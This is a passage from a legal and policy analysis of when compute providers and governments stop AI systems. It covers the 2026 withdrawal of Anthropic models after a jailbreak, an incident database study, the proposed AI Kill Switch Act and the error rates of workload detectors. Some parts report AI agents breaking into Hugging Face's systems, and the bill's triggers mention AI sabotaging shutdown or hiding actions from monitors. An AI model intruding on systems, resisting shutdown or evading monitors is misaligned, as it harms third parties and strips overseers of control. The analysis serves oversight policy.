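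The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that contributory infringement requires intent. A copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement, as the file-sharing company Grokster did by courting Napster users, or supplied a service tailored to it. Internet access has many lawful uses, as did the video recorder, whose makers the Court protected in 1984. A provider is therefore not liable merely because it knows that some customers will infringe. According to SCOTUSblog, the Court also saw considerable evidence that Cox had discouraged infringement.

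The record companies had argued that the DMCA's protection would be pointless if providers faced no liability for keeping repeat infringers. Thomas answered that the DMCA offers a defense and does not itself make anyone liable. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox lacked the necessary intent but thought the majority had gone too far. She would have left open other grounds for liability, such as aiding and abetting, and she warned that internet providers now had little reason to comply with the DMCA.

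Sotomayor's warning fits the theory of the removal threshold. Before the ruling, a provider that ignored notices risked damages of up to $150,000 for each work if the infringement was willful. If the ruling reduces L from 80 to 5 in the example above, while C stays at 20, the threshold for cutting off a customer rises from 20 to 80 percent. Providers should then disconnect fewer innocent customers and tolerate more guilty ones. It is too soon to know whether they have, and some will keep their termination policies because Congress could change the law.

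A compute provider, like Cox, sells a general-purpose service, so the ruling makes it harder to hold the provider liable for a customer's copyright infringement merely because it received complaints. The Congressional Research Service expects similar arguments over AI tools that people use to copy protected work. But the decision interprets copyright law, and Thomas observed that Congress usually says so expressly when it wants to make one party liable for another's wrongdoing. A statute could still make compute providers liable for dangerous workloads they knew about and failed to stop.

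## How AI systems have been stopped, or not stopped, so far

In June 2026, the US government used export controls, not liability, to force Anthropic to withdraw two AI models from customers around the world. Most of the people who lost access had done nothing wrong. But in most of the cases in a catalog of AI incidents, nobody stopped the harmful system.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

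Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners, who use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 went to the general public, with classifiers that block potentially harmful cybersecurity requests.

Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, alerted officials on the evening of 11 June, and that at least five other companies also called. The next day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but failed. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

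The formal order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic now needed a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., but Anthropic's other models stayed online.

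The letter gave no reason for the restrictions. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it and argued that the rules did not require them to. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access when it learned of the jailbreak.

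Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

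Anthropic's later tests support its objection. Amazon's report included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom it showed the report, also thought the government had overreacted. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that the government disclosed no specific national security finding, so outsiders cannot check its side of the argument.

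The Commerce Department let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after a shutdown of about 18 days. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce.

Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic had already chosen what was in effect a low removal threshold, setting Fable's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Each mistake does the customer fairly little harm, because Fable's blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Withdrawing Fable altogether harmed every customer much more.

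### Effects on customers

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that when Fable became unavailable, developers found automated work stopped partway through, and companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. GitHub (2026) removed Fable from all versions of Copilot, its coding assistant, but could still offer Anthropic's other models.

The shutdown also affected people who protect computer systems from attack. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision. Some feared that an order meant to prevent hacking would weaken American defenses.

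One customer, an American company called Legion that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion had a contract for access to Fable and was building the model into its products. Legion said it lost access because it employed developers in Canada. But Anthropic had withdrawn Fable from everyone, so Legion would have lost access even with an entirely American staff. Its complaint did not fault Anthropic, which it said "took no independent action" and had only obeyed the government.

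These accounts show what kinds of disruption occurred, but not how many jobs failed or how much money customers lost. The damage was probably smaller than it would have been for an established model, because Fable had been public for only three days and few businesses could have come to depend on it.

### Collateral suspension by legal order

The government was apparently concerned that someone would use the jailbreak to attack computer systems. But its order separated users by nationality, which is a poor guide to who might do that, since Americans could use the jailbreak too and most foreign customers presumably had no such plans. Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners, so it had to cut off Americans as well. This collateral suspension was larger than the Railway outage, since Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

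Blocking everyone outside the United States would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals living there. Suppose a user with an American address has a 5 percent chance of being a foreign national. At the 20 percent removal threshold from the earlier example, the company would keep this user. If the threat of prosecution raises the loss from leaving a violation alone from 80 to 2,000, the threshold falls to 20 / 2,020, or about 1 percent, and the company cuts the user off. These numbers are invented, but they show how a severe penalty can lead a company to suspend many innocent customers when it can't identify the ones the law covers.

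Very heavy civil liability could have the same effect, but the June case is weak evidence of what companies do to avoid being sued. A host that fears liability decides for itself whether to act on a complaint. Anthropic had decided to keep Fable online, and did so until the government ordered otherwise. It did this mainly because it thought the jailbreak was minor, so immunity for removal would probably have changed little. The order also went to the models' developer, and none of the cloud companies that offered Fable (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) had to decide whether to suspend a customer.

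The order's legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells a single company that it needs an export license. The department cited a rule about military intelligence in a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, yet restricted foreigners of every nationality. The essay also questions whether answering a user's prompt counts as exporting a model, since the user never receives its code or weights (the numbers set during training). The department had previously classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

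A compute provider that received a similar letter about a customer's workload could raise the same objection. But it would risk prosecution if it kept the workload running while a court considered the objection, so even a doubtful order can be effective.

The threat of another order may also affect companies that never receive one. Kessler told Congress that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate before releasing a model. In late June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but argued that such requests should not become normal. Anthropic warned investors that the government could take similar action again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

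### Stops in the AI Incident Database

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, looked for cases in which someone had stopped a harmful AI system. He used a copy of the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near harms, with 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. He set aside 80 to develop his method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then each classified the other 1,400 independently. Perez excluded 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

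Nobody stopped the system in 972 of these incidents, or about 80 percent. The table shows what happened in the other 241.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of all incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision by a private organization, such as the developer | 76 | 6.3% | 31.5% |
| Order from a government or regulator | 58 | 4.8% | 24.1% |
| Court order | 41 | 3.4% | 17.0% |
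| Platform or cloud provider | 34 | 2.8% | 14.1% |
| Automatic cutoff inside the system | 32 | 2.6% | 13.3% |

Platforms and cloud providers stopped the system in 34 incidents, fewer than 3 percent of the total. This category includes platforms that carry AI-generated material, so the share for compute providers alone is lower unless they made all 34 stops.

The two language models agreed on what had stopped the system, if anything, in about 80 percent of the incidents. That sounds better than it is, because coders who mostly answer "no stop" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Here it was 0.46:

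(0.80 − 0.63) / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 0.46,

where 0.63 is the chance agreement that Perez's two figures imply. He points out that kappa can be harsh when most cases fall into one category. He also rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or serious, and changed the classification of five.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the definition of a stop. Perez does not count a system's withdrawal after the harm is complete. He therefore recorded no stop when a shopping mall withdrew its security robots within days of one hitting a child, but he did record one when Uber suspended its self-driving tests after a car had killed a pedestrian. When Perez resolved the disputed classifications the other way, the share with no stop rose to about 86 percent, so the main result does not depend on a few such cases.

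Perez also asked whether anyone could have stopped the 972 systems that kept running. He concluded that in 340 cases someone had the means and authority but did not use them. In another 506, the technology existed but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to require its use, and in the remaining 126 the technology was missing. These figures are less reliable, since the language models agreed on only about 60 percent of the judgments behind them. The count of 506 also depends on Perez's decision to treat deepfakes and similar material on platforms as a legal problem, although he accepts that software cannot reliably screen it out in advance.

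Removal immunity could matter in some of the 340 cases, if the people who failed to act were afraid of being sued. But the classification does not show whether they feared a lawsuit, did not know about the harm or saw no reason to intervene. Immunity would not supply missing technology, which was the usual problem with agentic systems (those that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision). Among the agentic systems that nobody could have stopped at the time, the technology to stop them was missing in 30 cases and the authority in only five.

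Agentic systems were stopped in 32 percent of incidents, compared with 18 percent for other systems. Perez treats this result cautiously because the language models often gave conflicting assessments of how autonomous a system was. Two thirds of the 120 agentic incidents also involved physical harm, often from vehicles or robots, so they provide little evidence about software running in a data center.

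The law did not require anyone to stop most of these systems, so the 80 percent figure is not a rate of under-removal. It probably also understates how often people intervene successfully, because a stop that prevents all harm is less likely to be reported. The database also doesn't show how often people stop AI systems needlessly, so Perez's results could be the same even if cloud providers had shut down thousands more harmless workloads.

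### Stopping an intrusion from an unknown source

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

Hugging Face could act quickly because it only had to recognize that someone was inside its systems without permission. A compute provider trying to stop the same activity at its source would have needed to know which customer's workload was responsible, and Hugging Face could not have provided that information. If the provider had suspended every customer it suspected, it might have stopped the intrusion, but it would also have shut down innocent workloads.

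## What proposals to halt AI workloads would reward and punish

Two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, two members of Congress introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill, which is not law, would let the government order companies to slow or shut down powerful AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, though its main sponsor, California Democrat Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends.

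AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces an earlier California bill that would have placed duties directly on operators of large computing clusters. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. Among scholars, Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers help enforce AI rules, and Perez proposes emergency powers over the infrastructure AI agents run on. Each proposal could move a company's removal threshold, C / (C + L), by changing the cost of leaving a dangerous workload running (L) or of stopping a harmless one (C).

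| Proposal | Who must act | What triggers a stop | Effect on L | Effect on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies offering the largest AI systems | Government order after a defined incident | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | None |
| SB 1047's cluster duties | Operators of large computing clusters | Not specified | Small; the penalties are for lacking a way to stop | None |
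| Heim and colleagues | Compute providers | Missing approval, detected violation or government ruling | Depends on penalties still to be set | Not specified |
| Perez | Compute providers, model hosts and others | Government order to avert serious, imminent harm | Higher, by an unspecified amount | None |

### Which companies would have to act

The Kill Switch Act would cover a company that operates an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing, at US cloud prices, or a product that incorporates such a system. It would apply only if the company also offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

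The revenue test could exclude the newest models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so Fable earned nothing in 2025, and the act could not have covered it before 2027 if the test applies to each model separately. Anthropic would probably have qualified at once if the test applies to all of a company's AI systems together. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which would administer the act, could settle the question when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days and then every year.

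The bill probably doesn't cover a compute provider that only rents out machines. Perez reads the emergency orders as applying to the company that operates the AI system, but not to its compute provider. It is less clear whether the bill covers cloud companies that resell models, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft did with Fable. A cloud company that runs another developer's model on its own servers and earns $500 million from it seems to fit the definition, which does not require the company to have developed the model. But the sponsors' announcement, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), mentions only developers, so the sponsors may not have intended to include resellers. Few companies are likely to reach the revenue threshold, according to commentary in TechTarget.

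SB 1047 would have covered compute providers explicitly. It defined a computing cluster as a set of machines, joined by a very fast network, that could in theory perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second and that people could use to train AI. The duties applied when a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, which initially meant more than 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million. At full theoretical speed, the smallest such cluster would need

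10²⁶ / 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days,

to perform that many operations. In practice it would take longer, because training never uses a cluster's full capacity.

The operator had to identify these customers, record how they paid, assess whether they planned to train a covered model, and keep records for seven years. It also had to be able to promptly shut down all the resources a customer was using to train or run models. An operator that built only what the bill required could therefore have stopped all of a customer's models, but might have had no way to stop just one.

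### What would trigger a stop

Under the Kill Switch Act, DHS could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. It would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence first. An incident would count if an AI system did any of the following:

- sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- behaved in a way its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
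- concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

Some of these events could qualify without causing any harm, such as an agent changing its own safety restrictions without permission. The main safeguard against an excessive response is that an order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. DHS could order a company to suspend one account or pattern of use instead of a whole system. When writing the rules on shutdown capability, DHS would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and gentler measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

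Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to both the Hugging Face intrusion and the withdrawal of Fable, but as introduced it might not have covered either. The bill's definition excludes incidents that occur during structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the intrusion began during such a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. With Fable, the government was worried about a jailbreak and did not allege that the model had escaped control or caused damage on the scale the bill requires.

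Perez objects that the Kill Switch Act responds only to incidents that have already happened. He would let an agency order compute providers, model hosts and the companies that connect agents to their tools to interrupt specified activity when necessary to avert serious, imminent harm. This could prevent harm that the bill would only limit, but the agency would have to act on predictions, and some of them would be wrong.

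Perez's orders would also have to identify the activity and limit disruption to other users, which a compute provider may find difficult. In 2024, Heim and colleagues rated cutting off a customer's account as highly feasible, because providers already do it routinely. They judged that providers could not yet cut off a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. A provider ordered to halt one model might therefore have to suspend the customer's whole account, with the same collateral effects as Google's suspension of Railway.

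Even a well-aimed order may not stop an agent. As Perez explains, the program that directs an agent and the model it relies on usually run on different companies' servers. If one company shuts down the program's server, someone may restart the program elsewhere, and messages or payments the agent has already sent will remain. In the earlier example, society lost 60 when a host removed something lawful and 140 when a violation stayed up, which gave a threshold of 30 percent. If stopping the workload at one provider prevents only half the harm, the threshold rises to 60 / (60 + 70), or about 46 percent. An agency should therefore want stronger evidence before ordering a stop likely to be only partly effective.

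Heim and colleagues also suggest a trigger that is easier to check. Before providing enough computing to train a model above a set size, a provider could require proof that the developer had notified the government or obtained any necessary approval. The provider would then check for a document instead of estimating the probability of danger. Mistakes would still occur, but most would delay a job that had not started, which usually does less harm than interrupting one that is running. If a running workload looked suspicious, the provider could limit its computing power while investigating, much as a bank holds a payment for review.

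SB 1047 would have required cluster operators to be able to stop a customer's models, but it did not specify when to stop them. That decision would have depended on the operators' contracts, other laws and their own judgment.

Any system of stop orders also needs protection against false ones. Perez warns that a system that obeys anyone who asks plausibly is as easy to hijack as to halt. He would require providers to verify who sent an order and whether that person had the authority to issue it. Without such checks, providers can end up obeying impostors, as the Dutch hosts did when they obeyed an invented lawyer.

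### What inaction would cost

The Kill Switch Act would allow fines of up to $2 million a day for most violations, such as failing to maintain a shutdown capability or to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. The maximum would rise to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, which would require a company to carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users where practicable, and confirm to DHS that it has complied. DHS could impose a fine only after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

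A company that earned exactly $500 million a year from the system would average about $1.4 million a day in revenue. Defying a shutdown order could cost it nearly 15 times that amount a day, so it would almost certainly obey, however weak it thought the evidence was. A company earning more than $7.3 billion a year would lose more revenue from each day of a total shutdown than it would pay in fines, but it would still have good reason to obey because the Attorney General could go to court to enforce the order.

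The bill would not fine a company merely for failing to suspend a suspicious customer before an order arrived. But the threat of an order could make early suspensions more attractive. Suppose that suspending an account would cost a company $50,000 in revenue, and that a covered incident would lead to an order one time in ten, at a cost of $10 million. Leaving a dangerous account alone would then cost an average of $1 million, and the company would save money by suspending any account with more than a

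50,000 / 1,000,000 = 5 percent

chance of causing an incident. These numbers are invented, but they show how a power aimed at whole AI systems could lead to the suspension of many innocent accounts.

The reporting duty could discourage companies from monitoring their systems. The duty begins when a company becomes aware of an incident, so companies that monitor closely will have more to report, and each report could lead to an order. The bill partly offsets this by requiring DHS to consider good-faith efforts to comply when it sets a fine. It also excuses minor violations that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them.

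SB 1047's penalties were much smaller for cluster operators than for developers. An operator faced up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, capped at $10 million for related violations. A developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could owe 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, which is at least $10 million for a model above the $100 million threshold. The Attorney General could also seek damages from either.

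The bill did not tell operators when to stop a workload, so these penalties would have left L almost unchanged for that decision. But they could have raised it indirectly. If a customer's model had caused a disaster, the victims could have argued that the operator had the means to stop it and was negligent not to use them.

Heim and colleagues argue that compute providers should have legal obligations as enforcers, but their description of that role does not set a penalty for failing to act. The penalty would matter most for borderline workloads. A provider that only suspects a customer of hiding a training run must weigh any fine against losing the account, but it has little reason to hesitate when a customer plainly lacks a required license.

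### Who would pay for a mistaken stop

The Kill Switch Act gives no immunity to a company that stops a system and no compensation to its customers. A customer could still sue the company over a mistaken shutdown, but a company that obeyed a binding order would probably have a good defense. After Fable's withdrawal, Legion sued the government and did not blame Anthropic. If such suits failed, customers would usually bear the loss. DHS would decide whether to issue an order and would pay nothing for a mistaken one, so it might act on less evidence than if it had to compensate the people affected.

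The company would have 48 hours after the order to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS would have five days to respond. If DHS did not answer in time, the request would fail automatically. The order would remain in force throughout, so a company that took the full 48 hours could wait a week for a first answer. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, but the bill does not specify whether the court could pause it in the meantime. Customers would have no right to use either procedure, even if the shutdown harmed them more than it harmed the company.

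Outsiders might struggle to find out how many orders were mistaken. DHS would have to explain each order to Congress, but nonpublic information that companies submitted would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws.

South Korea already has a somewhat more lenient rule. According to Perez, the head of any central government agency there can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, but the recipient may refuse for "good cause". That exception could protect innocent users if the recipient has better evidence than the agency, but it could also cause a dangerous delay if the recipient is wrong.

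Perez's own plan has stronger limits than the Kill Switch Act. Each order would have to state its reasons, set conditions for restarting the system, and expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that the order was necessary. Anyone affected could seek prompt review. The Kill Switch Act doesn't require orders to include an expiry date or conditions for restarting, so a company might not know what it had to fix.

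Perez does not propose compensation, but he would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum level of service when an AI system they use goes down. A hospital, for example, would need to be able to triage patients without it. This would protect the public from the worst effects of a mistaken stop, but the institutions that depend on AI would bear the expense.

Customers can also protect themselves in advance. Some companies are already writing terms similar to a kill switch into their contracts with AI vendors, according to TechTarget. The same negotiations could settle who pays when a vendor stops a system by mistake.

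SB 1047 expressly preserved existing legal rights and remedies. If an operator had wrongly stopped a customer's training run, the customer could still have sued, subject to any limits in the contract. The bill also required developers to consider whether a full shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, but it placed no similar duty on cluster operators.

### Adding removal immunity

Neither bill would grant removal immunity, and Perez does not propose it. The Kill Switch Act has larger fines than the TAKE IT DOWN Act but lacks its protection for good-faith removals. In a survey of 40 AI laws, standards and corporate policies, Perez found only seven with binding provisions on stopping AI, and none of those in force applied to the servers, processors or power supply that an AI system runs on. He was not looking for immunity and did not cover every country, so such an immunity may exist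 elsewhere.

The effect of an immunity would depend on who decided what to stop. An immunity that covered only companies obeying a government order would have little effect on over-removal, because the government would already have made that decision. It would mainly spare companies the cost of defending lawsuits. An immunity that covered providers suspending customers on their own suspicion would lower C in every doubtful case.

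The second kind of immunity would be riskier if legislators combined it with a heavy penalty for inaction. The table below uses the earlier formula, (C + R) / (C + L), for a provider that earns revenue R from a workload. Society's threshold is again 30 percent, and all the costs are illustrative.

| Legal change | C | L | R | Provider's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 20 | 40% |
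| Removal immunity | 1 | 80 | 20 | 26% |
| Heavier penalty for inaction | 20 | 200 | 20 | 18% |
| Heavier penalty and immunity | 1 | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Heavier penalty and a charge for wrongful stops | 57 | 200 | 20 | 30% |

As before, immunity alone brings the provider's threshold fairly close to society's, so it could help where providers hesitate mainly because they fear lawsuits. Under the heavier penalty, the provider already stops too many workloads, and immunity makes it stop even more. A legislature that wanted to keep the penalty would need to make wrongful stops more expensive for the provider instead of granting immunity.

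Immunity could also protect a provider that suspends a competitor's workloads. Many of the largest compute providers develop their own AI or have close partnerships with companies that do. Heim and colleagues acknowledge concerns about competition but expect their proposals to have a limited effect, because the proposals would apply only to providers and customers working at a very large scale. But customers at that scale have the fewest alternatives, and a developer that lost its cluster during a training run could fall months behind. Requiring providers to act in good faith would help only if the developer could find out why the provider had acted.

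Legislators could make immunity depend on giving the customer reasons and a way to get service restored. The DMCA's counter-notice procedure is a partial model, but its wait of at least two weeks would be far too long for a business whose AI service was offline.

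## How often an AI workload might be suspended wrongly

No compute provider appears to have published how often it wrongly suspends AI workloads. Any estimate has to start from the evidence on wrongly removed posts and accounts, adjust for how workloads differ, and use arithmetic where evidence is missing.

### How workloads differ from posts

A search engine that receives a takedown request usually knows little about the person who published the page, whereas a compute provider knows its customers' names, how they pay and how many machines they use. Only a few customers can afford to train the largest models, and Heim and colleagues suggest vetting them as thoroughly as banks vet their riskiest clients, which can include commissioning a report on who really owns the company. Providers could also ask customers to declare what they intend to run and compare that with what the machines are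 doing. If the two don't match, the provider can call the customer before suspending the workload.

The revenue at stake gives the provider a reason to make that call. But the Railway outage shows that an automated system can suspend even a very large customer before anyone contacts them, so these advantages reduce mistakes only if the provider uses them.

A provider often cannot see what a customer is running. According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), Amazon, Microsoft and Google all encrypt customers' stored data, and customers of Amazon and Microsoft can keep the keys themselves. All three companies also offer confidential computing, which runs a job in an isolated part of the hardware that the provider's own staff cannot read. Lu argues that an American law forcing providers to search encrypted workloads could breach the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, and that forcing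 them to write decryption tools could breach the protection of free speech. A duty to report how much computing a customer uses would be legally safer, but the provider would still have to judge danger without seeing the workload itself.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) used the electricity drawn by a single Nvidia H200 processor to tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy. But training a model to fold proteins for new medicines might produce much the same readings as training one to design toxins.

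Emergencies are also rare, so staff get little practice. In the incident database that Perez studied, only two of 1,213 cases involved a system that resisted being stopped. He also points out that laboratory experiments on such behavior don't show what share of systems would behave this way in the real world. When a real case arises, the people deciding may have very little time, as Anthropic found in June. Wrongly suspending an account can also affect far more people than wrongly removing a post, because one account may serve millions of users.

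These differences affect some customers more than others. A provider knows its frontier-scale customers (those training or running the most advanced models), can reach them quickly and wants to keep them. Given the close ties between leading AI developers and compute providers, the greater risk may be that the provider does too little. Wrongful suspensions of these customers should be rare but very damaging. Small customers are in much the same position as people who post on a large platform. Software detects the supposed violation, the provider has little revenue to lose, and the customer gets an appeal form. We should expect most wrongful suspensions to affect these smaller customers.

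### Rare dangers and false alarms

Suppose that providers are running a million workloads and that ten are dangerous. A detector catches 99 percent of the dangerous workloads and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. On average it will flag 9.9 dangerous workloads and about 1,000 harmless ones, so its precision is

9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1 percent.

The detector classifies 99.9 percent of workloads correctly, yet 99 percent of its alarms are false. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), in a discussion of tools that predict violent crime, notes that doctors face the same problem when they screen for a rare disease. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) criticizes the EU's top court for failing to address this problem in a ruling on the screening of air passengers.

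Whether the provider suspends flagged workloads depends on its removal threshold. In the earlier example, a provider with removal immunity had a threshold of about 1.2 percent (C = 1, L = 80). If it has no information beyond the alarm, it will leave every flagged workload running, including the dangerous ones. If a new law raises the penalty for inaction tenfold, to L = 800, the threshold falls to 1 / 801, or about 0.12 percent, and the provider suspends all 1,010 workloads. Wrongful suspensions rise from zero to 1,000, although the detector is no worse.

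Revenue can prevent this. If the provider also earns 20 from each workload, the same increase in L lowers its threshold from 26 percent to 2.6 percent, which is still above the detector's precision. L would have to reach about 2,100 before the provider suspended everyone. A heavy penalty combined with immunity would therefore do the most harm to customers who bring in little revenue.

The table shows what happens to the detector's alarms under different assumptions.

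| Situation | Dangerous workloads flagged | Harmless workloads flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Detector wrongly flags 3.06% of harmless workloads | 9.9 | 30,600 | 0.03% |
| Original detector plus an independent check | 9.4 | 10 | 48% |
| Original detector plus a check that shares half its errors | 9.4 | 505 | 1.8% |
| Original detector applied only to 200 frontier-scale workloads, one of them dangerous | 0.99 | 0.2 | 83% |

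The 3.06 percent in the second row comes from a real classifier, described in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). It detects training runs from readings that Nvidia processors already report, such as power use and temperature. On ordinary workloads it recognized 98.9 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of everything else. Training runs made up 97.4 percent of the workloads it flagged, but the published rates imply that they also made up slightly more than half of all the test workloads. If only one workload in a hundred were a training run, the 97.4 percent would drop to about 25 percent. Detecting a training run is also much easier than judging whether a workload is dangerous. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to set the classifier to catch every training run, and a compute provider to demand stronger evidence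 to spare legitimate customers. A large penalty for inaction would push the provider toward the regulator's setting.

Detectors that look for misuse do worse. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested software that checks the record of an AI agent's actions for signs that someone has taken it over, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page. One detector did respectably on a standard measure, rating a hijacked session as more suspicious than a harmless one 88 percent of the time. But when 2 percent of sessions were attacks, only 7.6 percent of its alarms were real, or about 12 false alarms for each real one. Dangerous workloads in the million-workload example are 2,000 times rarer than attacks were in that test.

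Abbasi and colleagues also found that the detector's precision ranged from 3.9 to 11.7 percent, depending on how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks. A provider with many cybersecurity firms as customers could therefore see far more false alarms than one that mostly hosts shopping sites. In addition, none of the detectors trained on one set of test cases did better than chance on a different set. Providers have seen few truly dangerous workloads, so they would have to train their detectors largely on simulated ones, which might not resemble real ones.

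### A second check

In the third row of the table, a second reviewer examines every flagged workload, recognizing 95 percent of the dangerous ones and clearing 99 percent of the harmless ones. The reviewer is less accurate than the detector at both tasks, yet wrongful suspensions fall from 1,000 to about 10. However, the provider misses an average of 0.5 more dangerous workloads. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes the same trade-off mathematically. Requiring more matching signals reduces the number of innocent people flagged very quickly at first, but the gains shrink once real targets also start to escape.

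A second check works only if the reviewer makes different mistakes from the detector. In the fourth row, the reviewer is certain to wrongly flag half of the harmless workloads that the detector flagged, so precision rises only from 1 percent to 1.8 percent. This can be worse than having no second check. Under immunity, the provider would not act at 1 percent, but 1.8 percent is above its 1.2 percent threshold, so it would stop the dangerous workloads and also suspend 505 harmless ones it would otherwise have left running.

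Independent checks are hard to find. Gargiulo's method and Rahman and Tajdari's both rely on power use, so both might misclassify a harmless job that draws electricity like a training run. The two language models in Perez's study sometimes made the same mistake, even though they came from rival companies. As for human reviewers, Perez cites research showing that people tend to defer to a machine even when it is wrong, and that their attention fades when a monitoring job rarely requires them to act. A reviewer who has dismissed 300 false alarms in a row may dismiss the next alarm without looking.

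A better second check would use a different kind of evidence, such as the customer's declaration, its license or its answers by phone. Customers can lie, but this check would often let an honest one clear up a misunderstanding in minutes. As the removal threshold implies, a provider that cannot be sued has little reason to pay for such a check, so a law that grants immunity would probably need to make it conditional on the check.

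Providers can also avoid many false alarms by examining fewer workloads. Heim and colleagues propose ignoring the vast majority based on size alone. In the last row of the table, this raises precision to 83 percent without any improvement in the detector, but it leaves the other nine dangerous workloads unexamined. That might be acceptable for a rule about training very large models, which requires enormous clusters. It would be a poor way to find an agent that is attacking other companies' computers, because such an agent may need only a modest account.

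### When many false alarms are acceptable

Whether a provider suspends too many workloads depends on how much harm the correct suspensions prevent, as well as on how many suspensions are wrongful. In the original example, the detector flags about 101 harmless workloads for each dangerous one. Suspending every flagged workload therefore does more good than harm if a dangerous workload would cause more than about 101 times as much damage as a wrongful suspension.

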